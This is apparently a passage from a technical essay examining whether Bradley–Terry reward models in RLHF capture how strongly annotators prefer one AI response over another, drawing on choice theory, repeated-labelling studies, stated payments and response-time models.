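- Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte.

For someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month, plans X and X′ both cost $50.16, which is $11.30 less than Y. Plan X has almost the same monthly fee as Y, so the feature differences add up to $11.40, and the ratio of the saving to that sum is 0.99. Plan X′ has a much higher monthly fee and a much lower price per gigabyte, so the differences add up to $53.40 and the ratio is 0.21. Shubatt and Yang's theory predicts that people will make more mistakes comparing X′ with Y than X with Y, even though the saving is the same.

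They tested the theory on three large datasets of choices, one between goods with several features, one between gambles, and one between payments at different dates. The experimenters had fixed each good's value in advance, so choosing the less valuable one was clearly a mistake. People made mistakes more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest as when it was highest, and were also more than four times as likely to change their answers when the same question came up again. The other two datasets showed similarly strong patterns, although identifying mistakes there depended on a fitted model of each kind of preference.

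A low ratio can result from a small difference in value as well as from difficult tradeoffs, so the fourfold increase does not isolate the effect of similarity. But Shubatt and Yang found that their measure explained much of the variation in choices that existing models missed. The measure outperformed the leading models of gambles and of dated payments by 10% to 22%.

If the theory is right, choice frequencies are least informative about intensity when one option dominates, because the ratio is then 1 whether the advantage is worth a cent or a thousand dollars. Annotators should choose a corrected response over the original just as consistently when the correction fixes a spelling error as when it fixes dangerous medical advice, since both corrections improve the response in one respect and leave the rest unchanged.

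### Two unknowns for each pair

Measuring intensity with the moderate utility model requires separating u from d, and He and Natenzon note that this can't be done using only choices between pairs from a finite set. Those choices do reveal how the options rank and sometimes which of two distances is larger. In the rectangle example, the largest rectangle had the same advantage over the similar rectangle as over the different one, but it beat the similar one more often, so the similar one must have been closer to it.

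Even data that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly leave u uncertain. For the earlier annotator, the model gave A, B and C rewards of 3, 2 and 0, which put B two thirds of the way from C to A. If distances can vary, B could be anywhere from 44% to 89% of the way, even with a logistic link function. The table gives three possibilities.

| Position of B, with C at 0 and A at 1 | Distance between A and B | Distance between B and C | Distance between A and C |
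|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.333 |
| 0.67 (Bradley–Terry) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.333 |

In every row, dividing the utility differences by the distances gives 1 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 3 for A and C, so the choice frequencies are identical. Changing only the link function could never put B's utility below the midpoint between A's and C's, but letting the distances vary can. When B is below the midpoint, an even gamble between A and C is better than B.

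More responses would not remove this uncertainty. Any set of distances between 1 and 2 obeys the triangle inequality, because any two of them add up to at least 2. We can therefore take rewards that fit the data perfectly and stretch any part of the scale to twice its length. Each utility difference then grows by a factor between 1 and 2. If we increase the distance for that pair by the same factor, all the choice frequencies stay the same. Checking whether log-odds add up can show that a Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but passing the check does not show that its rewards measure intensity.

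The Bradley–Terry model's common unit for all prompts has the same weakness, because it depends on assuming that every distance is 1.

To separate u from d, developers need further assumptions or other kinds of data. Shubatt and Yang calculate distances from prices, probabilities and dates, but a text has no agreed list of features with known values. Developers could measure how similarly two responses are worded, although changing one word in a medical answer can reverse the advice. They could also collect response times or ask how much money an improvement would be worth.

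### Can choice frequencies express intensity at all?

Baccelli and Mongin object more generally that the differences in a utility scale mean only what the axioms behind the scale mean. The axioms of random choice concern how often a person chooses one option over another, not how much the person prefers it. In their view, Debreu's theorem therefore supplies a scale of differences but not of preference intensities.

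They add that the theory was developed for people who have no stable ranking or who make mistakes in acting on one. They find it very strange to credit such people with an ordering of preference differences, which is more demanding than a ranking. This objection seems less persuasive for people who make mistakes. A tired annotator may sometimes click on dangerous advice and still care a great deal about avoiding it. And when Debreu's conditions hold, the choices a person makes more than half the time between pairs of options form a consistent ranking.

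Suppes and Luce could best reply that scales often get their meaning from evidence outside the axioms. Their *Representational Measurement Theory* describes measurement as an attempt to understand when observations can be "usefully recoded" as familiar mathematical structures. We can use the length of a column of mercury to measure temperature because it agrees with other thermometers and appears in reliable laws. Choice frequencies could measure intensity in the same way if they agreed with other signs of how much people care.

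In *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) start from preference strength and explicitly assume that the more strongly a person prefers an option, the more likely they are to choose it. They do not assume a logistic or normal curve, and warn that those curves can lead researchers to mistaken conclusions.

Without such a curve, choice frequencies give only the order of the differences, as in the earlier example with a finite set of options. One of their examples shows that that order may not even be enough to tell whether a person likes or dislikes risk. A person who likes risk and a person who dislikes it each choose among a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40, and $25 for certain, and the law predicts the same order of choice frequencies for both.

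This reply answers Baccelli and Mongin's objection about the axioms, but it makes the connection between frequency and intensity an empirical claim. The corresponding claim about perception fails for the rectangles, where the same difference in area produced frequencies of 85% and 67%. The claim could still hold for pairs that are equally easy to compare, such as the QR codes, but we would need an independent way to identify such pairs.

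Baccelli and Mongin accept one way of measuring intensity from choices. In 1955, Suppes and Muriel Winet imagined a woman who owns a toaster and a floor waxer and can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her decision directly compares two improvements, so axioms about such decisions concern preference differences. Ten years later, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had used the method.

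Developers could offer annotators a similar choice by showing them one response with a spelling error and another, to a different prompt, with dangerous medical advice, and letting them correct only one. Nearly everyone would presumably correct the medical advice, which would show that this correction matters more, even though annotators would choose either corrected response over its original nearly 100% of the time in an ordinary comparison.

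## Is annotator inconsistency error, indecision or disagreement?

Choice frequencies can also depend on things that have little to do with how two responses compare. Suppose annotators choose response A over B 73% of the time. The 27% of answers that favour B could come from four sources:

- Lapses of attention: an annotator who prefers A misreads a response or clicks the wrong button.
- Wavering: an annotator finds the two responses close and leans towards A, but sometimes picks B.
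- Changes of mind: an annotator who used to prefer A now prefers B.
- Stable differences between people: some annotators prefer B every time.

The Bradley–Terry model gives A the same lead in all four cases, as if each annotator wavered.

### Asking again

The table shows how often a second answer would differ from the first if each source acted alone.

| Source | Same person, same day | Same person, weeks later | Another person |
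|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses | Sometimes, even on easy pairs | Sometimes, even on easy pairs | Sometimes, even on easy pairs |
| Wavering | Often on close pairs | Often on close pairs | Often on close pairs |
| Changes of mind | Rarely | Often | Depends on who has changed |
| Stable differences | Never | Never | Often |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to measure the stable differences. Suppose each person has a fixed probability p of choosing A and answers independently each time. Two answers from that person differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Two answers from different people differ with probability 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of p over everyone. Averaging the first quantity over people and subtracting it from the second gives

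disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = 2 · Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p across people. If A wins 73% of the time overall, two different people disagree 39% of the time. If the same person asked twice also gives different answers 39% of the time, everyone wavers alike. If nobody ever gives different answers, 73% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B.

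*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines such checks, although its annotators judged how similar two responses were, not which was better. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and some pairs contained two identical responses to check attention. Individual annotators were highly consistent, but agreement between them about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This suggests stable differences in how people judge meaning.

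Repeating a question does not show whether someone has a preference. If votes split evenly between A and B, everyone may be indifferent and picking at random because the interface requires an answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that developers can measure indifference by letting annotators decline to choose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), whose participants compared answers to their own past questions, 18% of judgements were "about the same", which a forced choice would have turned into votes for one answer or the other.

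### How lapses compress the scale

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. They reasoned that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however much better one clip is, and assumed that 10% of answers were random. Half of those random answers pick each option, so

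observed p = 0.9 · F(d) + 0.05,

where d is the true difference in log-odds and F is the logistic function.

| True log-odds | Observed choice frequency | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 93.4% | 2.65 |
| 8 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

A fourfold difference in intensity, between 1 and 4, looks threefold. The scale barely changes between 4 and 8, because no choice frequency can exceed 95%.

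Lapses also stop log-odds from adding up. If A's utility is 2 above B's and B's is 2 above C's, a Bradley–Terry model would add the observed log-odds of 1.68 for each pair and predict that annotators choose A over C 96.6% of the time. They would actually do so 93.4% of the time. But a constant lapse rate keeps choice probabilities in the same order as the utility differences. It changes only the link function, so by Debreu's theorem, choices among a rich enough set of options would still determine the right scale.

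Developers can undo the compression if they know the lapse rate, but near the ceiling, small errors in that rate greatly change the estimated log-odds. An observed frequency of 93.4% implies true log-odds of 3.1 if 5% of answers are random, 4.0 if 10% are, and about 5 if 12% are.

The rate of random choice may also vary between pairs. If annotators skim medical answers and choose at random 30% of the time, but only 10% of the time for poems, a true difference of 4 appears as 1.64 for the medical answers and 2.65 for the poems. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by adding a second stage to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a label may flip with a probability that depends on the pair.

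Ordinary accuracy checks can miss this kind of compression. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the labels on randomly chosen comparisons and trained reward models on the resulting data. Swapping 10% of the labels, which has the same effect as answering 20% at random, lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping 16% halved that model's average reward difference between chosen and rejected responses. Halving the difference for a larger model required swapping 33%.

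### People who contradict themselves

The most detailed evidence on repeated choices concerns a moral question, not AI responses. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants answered at least half of the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in each session, with the layout varied to make them harder to recognise.

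Participants chose their own more frequent answer over 99% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Allowing for the spread between participants, two answers from the same person to a controversial pair would differ about 20% of the time.

Lapses explain little of the inconsistency. The researchers discarded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Careless answers tend to be fast, but answers that went against a participant's usual choice were slower. For one controversial pair, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice.

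Slow, inconsistent answers fit indecision better. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices and found that answers to controversial pairs were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart. This test is partly circular, because the repeated answers helped to determine the scores. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study of 404 people, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this circularity by calculating the scores from other pairs. They found the same relationship, which is good evidence that the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores can predict how consistently one person answers.

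Some participants may also have changed their minds. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that two models of the same person chose the same patient 83% of the time. But models of a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 choices are too few to determine a person's rule exactly. More than half of the apparent change could therefore come from the fitting. Keswani and colleagues found that a person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, as we would expect if people changed their minds, but the correlation was only −0.12.

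Many of the participants studied by Keswani and colleagues came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have been tired. Developers would want to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the researchers concluded that no one could tell from choices alone which had happened.

Comparisons of AI responses seem to produce more reversals, though the studies are smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, and some of the other answers may have changed to "about the same" rather than reversed. The figure was 74% when they had originally called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that gap could easily be chance. The researchers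 nevertheless dropped the weaker preferences when they tested their model, which removes small differences that a cardinal scale needs to represent.

Annotators often contradict themselves in other labelling work too. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) found that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, and that published studies rarely report this rate.

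In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated exactly the same AI response more than once on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference and another 14 involved one that the person made up on the spot. But they inferred this from the content, and someone who misplaced the slider would leave the same record as someone who had no opinion.

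### Why people disagree with each other

Early RLHF projects mostly treated agreement as a measure of quality. Annotators for Anthropic's 2022 dataset agreed with Anthropic's researchers 63% of the time, and Wu's participants matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT project tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This filter removes careless people, but also careful people whose tastes differ from the researchers'.

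In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

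| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row refers to mistakes by the AI, which some annotators miss or consider less serious than others do. Even if every such case counted as annotator error, most disagreements would have another plausible cause.

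Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreement, but they inferred the annotators' reasons. A difference in length between two responses does not prove that length decided anyone's vote, and someone who wavers about length would also produce divided labels. The strength of the ratings is better evidence. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. Annotators who found the responses nearly equal would rarely express such strong opposing preferences.

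Asking annotators to explain their labels is unreliable because people are poor at reporting why they made a choice. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They did not object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. A fluent explanation therefore does not show that an annotator chose a label deliberately, or for the stated reason.

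Reasons may be more useful when annotators return to judge them. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators decided how pairs of sentences were logically related and explained their answers. In a second round, they judged whether each answer and explanation, including their own, was valid. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Their estimates imply that a typical annotator departed from the consensus about 18% of the time but rejected their own earlier answer only about 7% of the time.

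Many answers that look like errors by the group's standard were therefore not errors by the annotator's own. With four annotators, the second figure could be anywhere from 2% to 21%. Wu's experiment also suggests that people may be too ready to defend an answer they recognise as theirs.

### What one noise term can represent

A single noise term describes wavering well if the pairs are equally easy to compare. An annotator who often reverses a choice between two responses of similar value has only a small preference between them, and the kidney studies suggest that such reversals are common.

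Lapses need their own term because they cap choice frequencies below 1, whereas the logistic curve can get arbitrarily close to 1. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for systems that learn from preferences, simulated annotators with one setting for how randomly they choose and another for how often they flip an answer by mistake. Raising the noise scale cannot replace the second setting, because it shrinks all log-odds by the same factor. Doubling the scale turns log-odds of 4 and 1 into 2 and 0.5, which preserves their fourfold ratio, whereas lapses change that ratio.

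Annotators with no preference do little harm if they choose at random, since the fitted difference in reward is then close to zero. But people often make such choices based on something irrelevant. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, which gives log-odds of nearly 1.4 between identical goods. Showing responses in random order cancels a bias towards one side of the screen, but not a habit of picking the longer response.

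The model's errors are largest when annotators change their minds or consistently disagree with each other. If 73% of annotators have log-odds of 4 in favour of A and 27% have log-odds of 4 in favour of B, A wins 72% of the comparisons and the fitted difference is 0.95. This implies a weak preference, although every annotator has a strong one. The result is the same if one annotator has log-odds of 4 in favour of A for 73% of the study and then switches sides.

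Reward models trained on divided labels don't necessarily assign similar rewards to the two options. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models gave about as large a reward difference to pairs that divided annotators as to pairs on which they agreed, whether the models were trained on majority votes, which hide the division, or on every individual label.

Many proposals estimate how reliable each annotator is. Shejole and Agarwal (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a competence parameter for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability together with a "true" preference for each pair. These methods make sense for spotting people who click at random. But suppose nine annotators always prefer the shorter answer and a tenth always prefers the longer one. A method that assumes one true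 preference will score the tenth as always wrong, although repeating the questions would show that all ten are equally consistent.

Some estimates of how noisy the data are rest on the same assumption. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in some public datasets at up to nearly 50%. If half of all labels were random flips, the data would contain no information about anyone's preferences. They would contain a great deal if one half of the annotators reliably disagreed with the other, but no single reward could represent both groups' preferences.

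Removing inconsistent annotators can also change which values the reward reflects. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is not just symmetric noise. But careless answers could produce the same pattern if most of the content deserved a high rating, because random ratings average about 50.

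### One label per pair

When each pair has only one label, a reward model has to estimate choice frequencies from labels on similar pairs. If it predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time, the data do not show which of the four sources accounts for the other 27%, or whether an annotator would give the same answer a week later.

Collecting more labels from anonymous annotators would not show whether their inconsistency is error, indecision or disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of such labels for one pair reveals only the share favouring each option. Developers therefore cannot tell whether to average out the inconsistency, train different models for different users, or ask a clearer question.

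Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated answers for a small part of the data. For example, developers could get three labels for each of 1,000 pairs, two from the same person some days apart and one from someone else. If the same person's answers differed 20% of the time and different people's answers differed 39% of the time, the 19-point gap would have a standard error of about two points. About half of the disagreement between people would then come from stable differences. That share would be an average over the 1,000 pairs, and identifying the cause of disagreement on any particular pair would take many more labels.

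## Do Bradley–Terry scores agree with other measures of preference intensity?

Asking annotators the same question repeatedly helps explain why they are inconsistent, but checking whether Bradley–Terry scores measure intensity requires a measure that does not rely on inconsistency. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one.

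### Why yes-or-no labels are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only yes-or-no labels can always pick the available model that a developer likes best. Suppose two models respond differently to only two prompts, and model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question while model 2 writes the better poem. One developer gains 5 from the better medical answer and 1 from the better poem, so prefers model 1. Another gains 1 from the better medical answer and 5 from the better poem, so prefers model 2. Both would label every pair of responses the same way, so a training method would get the same data from each and pick the same model for both, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

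The theorem is about one developer's preferences, so it does not depend on disagreement between people. It also assumes that each label records only which response is better. If we knew the developers' choice probabilities, and the noise scale were 1 on both prompts, we could use the Bradley–Terry model to tell them apart. The developer who cares more about medicine would choose the better medical answer 99.3% of the time and the better poem 73% of the time. For the other developer, these percentages would be swapped.

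But the noise scale may differ between prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that choice probabilities then reveal only the ratio of rewards to noise on each prompt. If each developer's noise scale on a prompt equals their gain from the better response, both developers choose the better response 73% of the time on both prompts. The proof then works for choice probabilities too.

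### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the largest amount they would happily spend to get the better of two responses. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 of these judgements. The conversations came from Anthropic's dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. One annotator valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 more than a response containing only the error text "#NAME?". A slightly more informative definition of the nuclear family was worth 0.13 more than the alternative.

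The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Each response's implicit reward depends on how far training raises or lowers its probability. One version learned from yes-or-no labels through the Bradley–Terry model. Another learned from the payments by minimising the squared gap between each reward difference and the stated amount. On comparisons held back from training, the payment version's squared error was 55.92% lower than the Bradley–Terry version's.

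This figure depends partly on units. Rewards of 3, 6 and 9 are far from payments of 1, 2 and 3, but match them exactly when divided by three. Whitfill and Slocum reduced this problem by rescaling the payments to have the same standard deviation as the Bradley–Terry rewards. But a weak predictor still has a lower squared error if its predictions stay close to zero. If the Bradley–Terry differences and the payments both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.3, the average squared error is 1.4. Shrinking every Bradley–Terry difference to 30% of its size lowers the error to 0.91, a 35% improvement without any new information. If the Bradley–Terry differences were spread 1.5 times as widely as the payments, the best amount of shrinking would cut the error by 61%. Correlations between rewards and payments would be a fairer test, because they don't depend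 on units.

The comparison also does not show whether one person's choice frequencies match that person's payments. Each comparison in the training data had one label from one annotator, so the Bradley–Terry rewards came from generalising across texts. A direct test would have the same person choose between the same two responses many times and separately state a payment.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that payments measure preference intensity. Annotators compared two models that differed on three prompts. They gave a label and a payment for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. With one label per prompt, ordinary DPO in effect picks the model that wins at least two prompts, while the payment version of DPO picks the model with the higher total payment. The payment version selected the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.29%.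 The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that annotators preferred the payment version's choice in 32 of these, ordinary DPO's choice in 4, and neither in 12.

Adding up payments therefore predicted a person's overall judgement better than counting wins did. But some annotators may have reached that judgement by adding up the payments they had just stated. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several set-ups and expanded the one with promising results, which may have exaggerated the gap.

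When the researchers trained chatbots on the full dataset, the payment version beat GPT-4 on 5.9% of the prompts in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 3.8% for ordinary DPO. On 500 prompts, that would be about 30 wins against 19, and they give no margin of error. On held-out comparisons, the two versions favoured the annotators' preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). The payment version did better when the researchers weighted the comparisons by payment (56.7% against 52.8%) but worse on pairs of responses that differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%). We would expect this if payments shift training from style towards substance, although weighting by payment favours the method that learned from payments.

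### What a payment measures

The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments were usually similar, but people who label other users' conversations may have little personal use for either response. Some annotators did not think in terms of money and instead rated each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The researchers combined those ratings with the payments.

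Whitfill and Slocum also prove that, with enough data, payments always identify the best available model. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. This is reasonable for one person and small sums, but much less so when comparing people, because someone who values a dollar twice as highly will offer half as much for the same gain.

To put the annotators on a common scale, the researchers divided each annotator's payments by that annotator's standard deviation. They justify this step with a theorem that multiplying all of a developer's rewards by one positive number does not change which model is best. But different annotators labelled different comparisons in this dataset, so dividing one annotator's payments by 2 and another's by 10 changes how much each one's comparisons count. The step also assumes that everyone cares equally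 strongly on average, much as relative utilitarianism treats everyone's full range of utility as equal. Payments can therefore put one person's preferences across many prompts on a single scale, but comparing preferences between people requires a separate decision about what a dollar, or a standard deviation, is worth to each person.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley–Terry model on the grounds that it implies a logistic distribution of intensities, whereas the payments had a higher peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the model restricts only the noise. When a person compares A with B repeatedly, the momentary difference in utility follows a logistic distribution around u(A) − u(B). The fixed differences u(A) − u(B) can have any distribution across pairs. If the better response had a utility exactly 1 higher than the worse one in every pair, the intensities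 would all be equal, and the Bradley–Terry model could still be correct.

The Bradley–Terry model does not imply that the payments people report reflect the momentary difference in utility, including noise. If they did, the payments would have tails at least as heavy as those of the noise, and thin tails would count against the model.

### What response times add

Response times are cheaper to collect than payments, and they could replace some assumptions about noise. The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer show in *Time will tell* that choice frequencies do not reveal even which of two options has the higher utility if the noise averages zero but can otherwise have any shape, which may differ from pair to pair. Suppose A's momentary utility is 1 above B's 60% of the time and 2 below it 40% of the time. The person usually chooses A, even though B's utility is 0.2 higher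 on average.

The paper's example is a choice between one dollar for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. The person's utility for m dollars is m^α, where α varies with their attitude to risk and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. They take the gamble only when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. But the gamble's average utility is 0.05 higher than the dollar's, because the person sometimes strongly prefers the gamble and never strongly prefers the dollar.

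This result depends on giving one dollar a utility of 1 at every moment. If we give $20 a utility of 1 instead, the dollar comes out ahead by about 0.05. So averaging one person's changing tastes raises the same problem of choosing a unit as averaging different people's utilities.

Response times help because people usually decide faster when the difference in value is larger. Alós-Ferrer et al. assume that response time falls as the momentary difference in value grows, whichever option is ahead. They prove that if, for every time limit, a person has chosen A within that limit at least as often as B, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's. The table shows two annotators who each choose A in 60 of 100 comparisons.

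| | Within 5 seconds | Within 10 seconds | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A 20, B 10 | A 45, B 25 | A 60, B 40 |
| Annotator 2 | A 5, B 20 | A 25, B 30 | A 60, B 40 |

If A also leads at every time limit between these, annotator 1's answers reveal a preference for A. Annotator 2's quickest answers mostly favour B, so B may win less often but by larger margins, and the condition doesn't show which one annotator 2 prefers. It doesn't settle the choice between the gamble and the dollar either, because the fastest choices all favour the gamble while most choices overall favour the dollar.

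If the noise is symmetric, response times also rank preference intensities. For an option chosen with probability p, *Time will tell* uses the time by which the person has made a share (1 − p)/p of the choices for that option. Suppose an annotator chooses A over C 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The times to compare are then the 25th percentile for choices of A and the 67th percentile for choices of B. If these are 3 and 8 seconds, the shorter time for A means that A is further above C than B is. The method gives only the order of the differences, and it assumes that time and utility are related in the same way for both pairs. That assumption is doubtful for AI responses, because medical advice takes longer to check than spelling, and even more doubtful between people, because some read faster than others.

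### Estimating a group's average from response times

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, try to recover the average utility of a group from anonymous people who each answer once. They use the drift-diffusion model, a continuous version of counting evidence until one option leads by enough. The evidence for A over B drifts at a rate v, the person's utility difference, and also fluctuates at random. The person chooses A when the total reaches b, and B when it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is

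1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale of 1/(2b). A person with v = 1 and b = 0.5 and a person with v = 0.5 and b = 1 both choose A 73% of the time, but the more cautious person takes four times as long on average. Response times can therefore separate v from b, which choices alone cannot do.

For a known b, Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. They make the weight positive if the person chose A and negative if the person chose B, and prove that the average signed weight equals the group's average v. The table gives some weights for two values of b.

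| Response time | Weight if b is 0.5 | Weight if b is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 3.0 |
| 1 | Almost 0 | 0.16 |

If everyone has the same b, the method can estimate b from the response times too. With enough data, the method then finds the response with the highest average utility, which choices alone cannot guarantee.

Echenique and colleagues present this as a solution to Arrow's paradox, because response times measure intensity and so make utilities comparable. But much of the comparability comes from assuming that everyone has the same b. They prove that if b varies, the method estimates the lowest b in the group and applies it to everyone. If the lowest b is 0.5, a cautious person with a b of 1 who answers at time 0.25 gets a weight of 0.31 instead of 3.0. The estimate would then give little weight to cautious people, however much they cared. Echenique and colleagues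 suggest estimating b separately for known groups, such as people who used different interfaces, but this does not correct for differences within a group.

The model also fixes the size of the random fluctuations at 1 for everyone. Response times cannot test this assumption, because multiplying one person's utility differences, fluctuations and boundaries by ten would change neither their choices nor their response times.

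Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 98 people who made repeated choices between a smaller reward today and $10 later. The target was the average of separate Bradley–Terry fits for each person. On a scale where 1 means two sets of preference weights are exactly proportional, the method scored about 0.998 and an ordinary pooled fit about 0.993. The improvement is small, and using this target assumes that each person's Bradley–Terry scale is valid.

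Other recent methods make similar assumptions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that yes-or-no labels alone are not always enough to adapt a reward to new kinds of people. It uses response times to fix this, but sets b to one half for everyone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times to learn rewards from fewer comparisons. Its training loss prevents small errors in the response-time model from biasing the rewards.

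Results from real annotators of AI responses are less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trained reward models to give larger reward differences to comparisons that an annotator had answered faster. It ranked response times only within each annotator's work, so that fast readers would not seem to have stronger preferences. On simulated data, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. But among MultiPref's 227 annotators, response times were not a useful sign of intensity. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because the recorded times included other work, such as writing justifications.

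### When choices and valuations disagree

A Bradley–Terry score may disagree with a stated payment without either being wrong. Experiments on gambles have found similar disagreements since 1971. People choose the safer of two gambles more often than the values they state for the gambles would suggest. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise can cause such a gap even when preferences are stable.

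Suppose a person values a gamble at $10, but their answers contain normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $1 in stated values. They choose $12 for certain over the gamble about 69% of the time, but when asked to value the gamble, they name less than $12 about 98% of the time. The frequencies differ only because choices are noisier. If the noise is symmetric, the same underlying preference guarantees only that both frequencies fall on the same side of 50%.

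O'Donoghue and colleagues extended this reasoning to groups and applied it to 323 earlier experiments, plus 424 in which the same participants made choices and stated values. The data were consistent with stable preferences in 80% to 90% of the experiments. A more powerful test, which linked each participant's choices to their own stated values and assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed, rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. The deviations had no consistent direction, since choices implied more caution than stated values in about half the sets. The stated values were not symmetric around their average, so assuming normal distributions may explain some of the rejections.

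Given these results, a mismatch between Bradley–Terry scores and payments is weaker evidence against either measure. But the results also suggest that noise depends partly on how researchers ask the question. If preferences are stable, choices in these experiments were noisier than stated values. In the example, the $12 is worth $2 more than the gamble in both tasks, but the log-odds are 0.8 for choices and 3.8 for stated values. Log-odds from the two tasks would therefore imply different intensities even for the same person.

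### Asking how strong a preference is

Developers can also ask annotators to rate the strength of each preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta used such ratings for its Llama 2 models. If d is the reward difference and m is a margin based on the ratings, the loss for a comparison becomes

ln(1 + exp(−(d − m))).

If an annotator scores two responses 5 and 2, the margin in the loss might be 3. The reward difference must then be 3 larger to reach the same loss as without a margin. The margin puts preference intensity directly into the rewards, but it treats every step on the rating scale as equal. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because its benefits had diminished.

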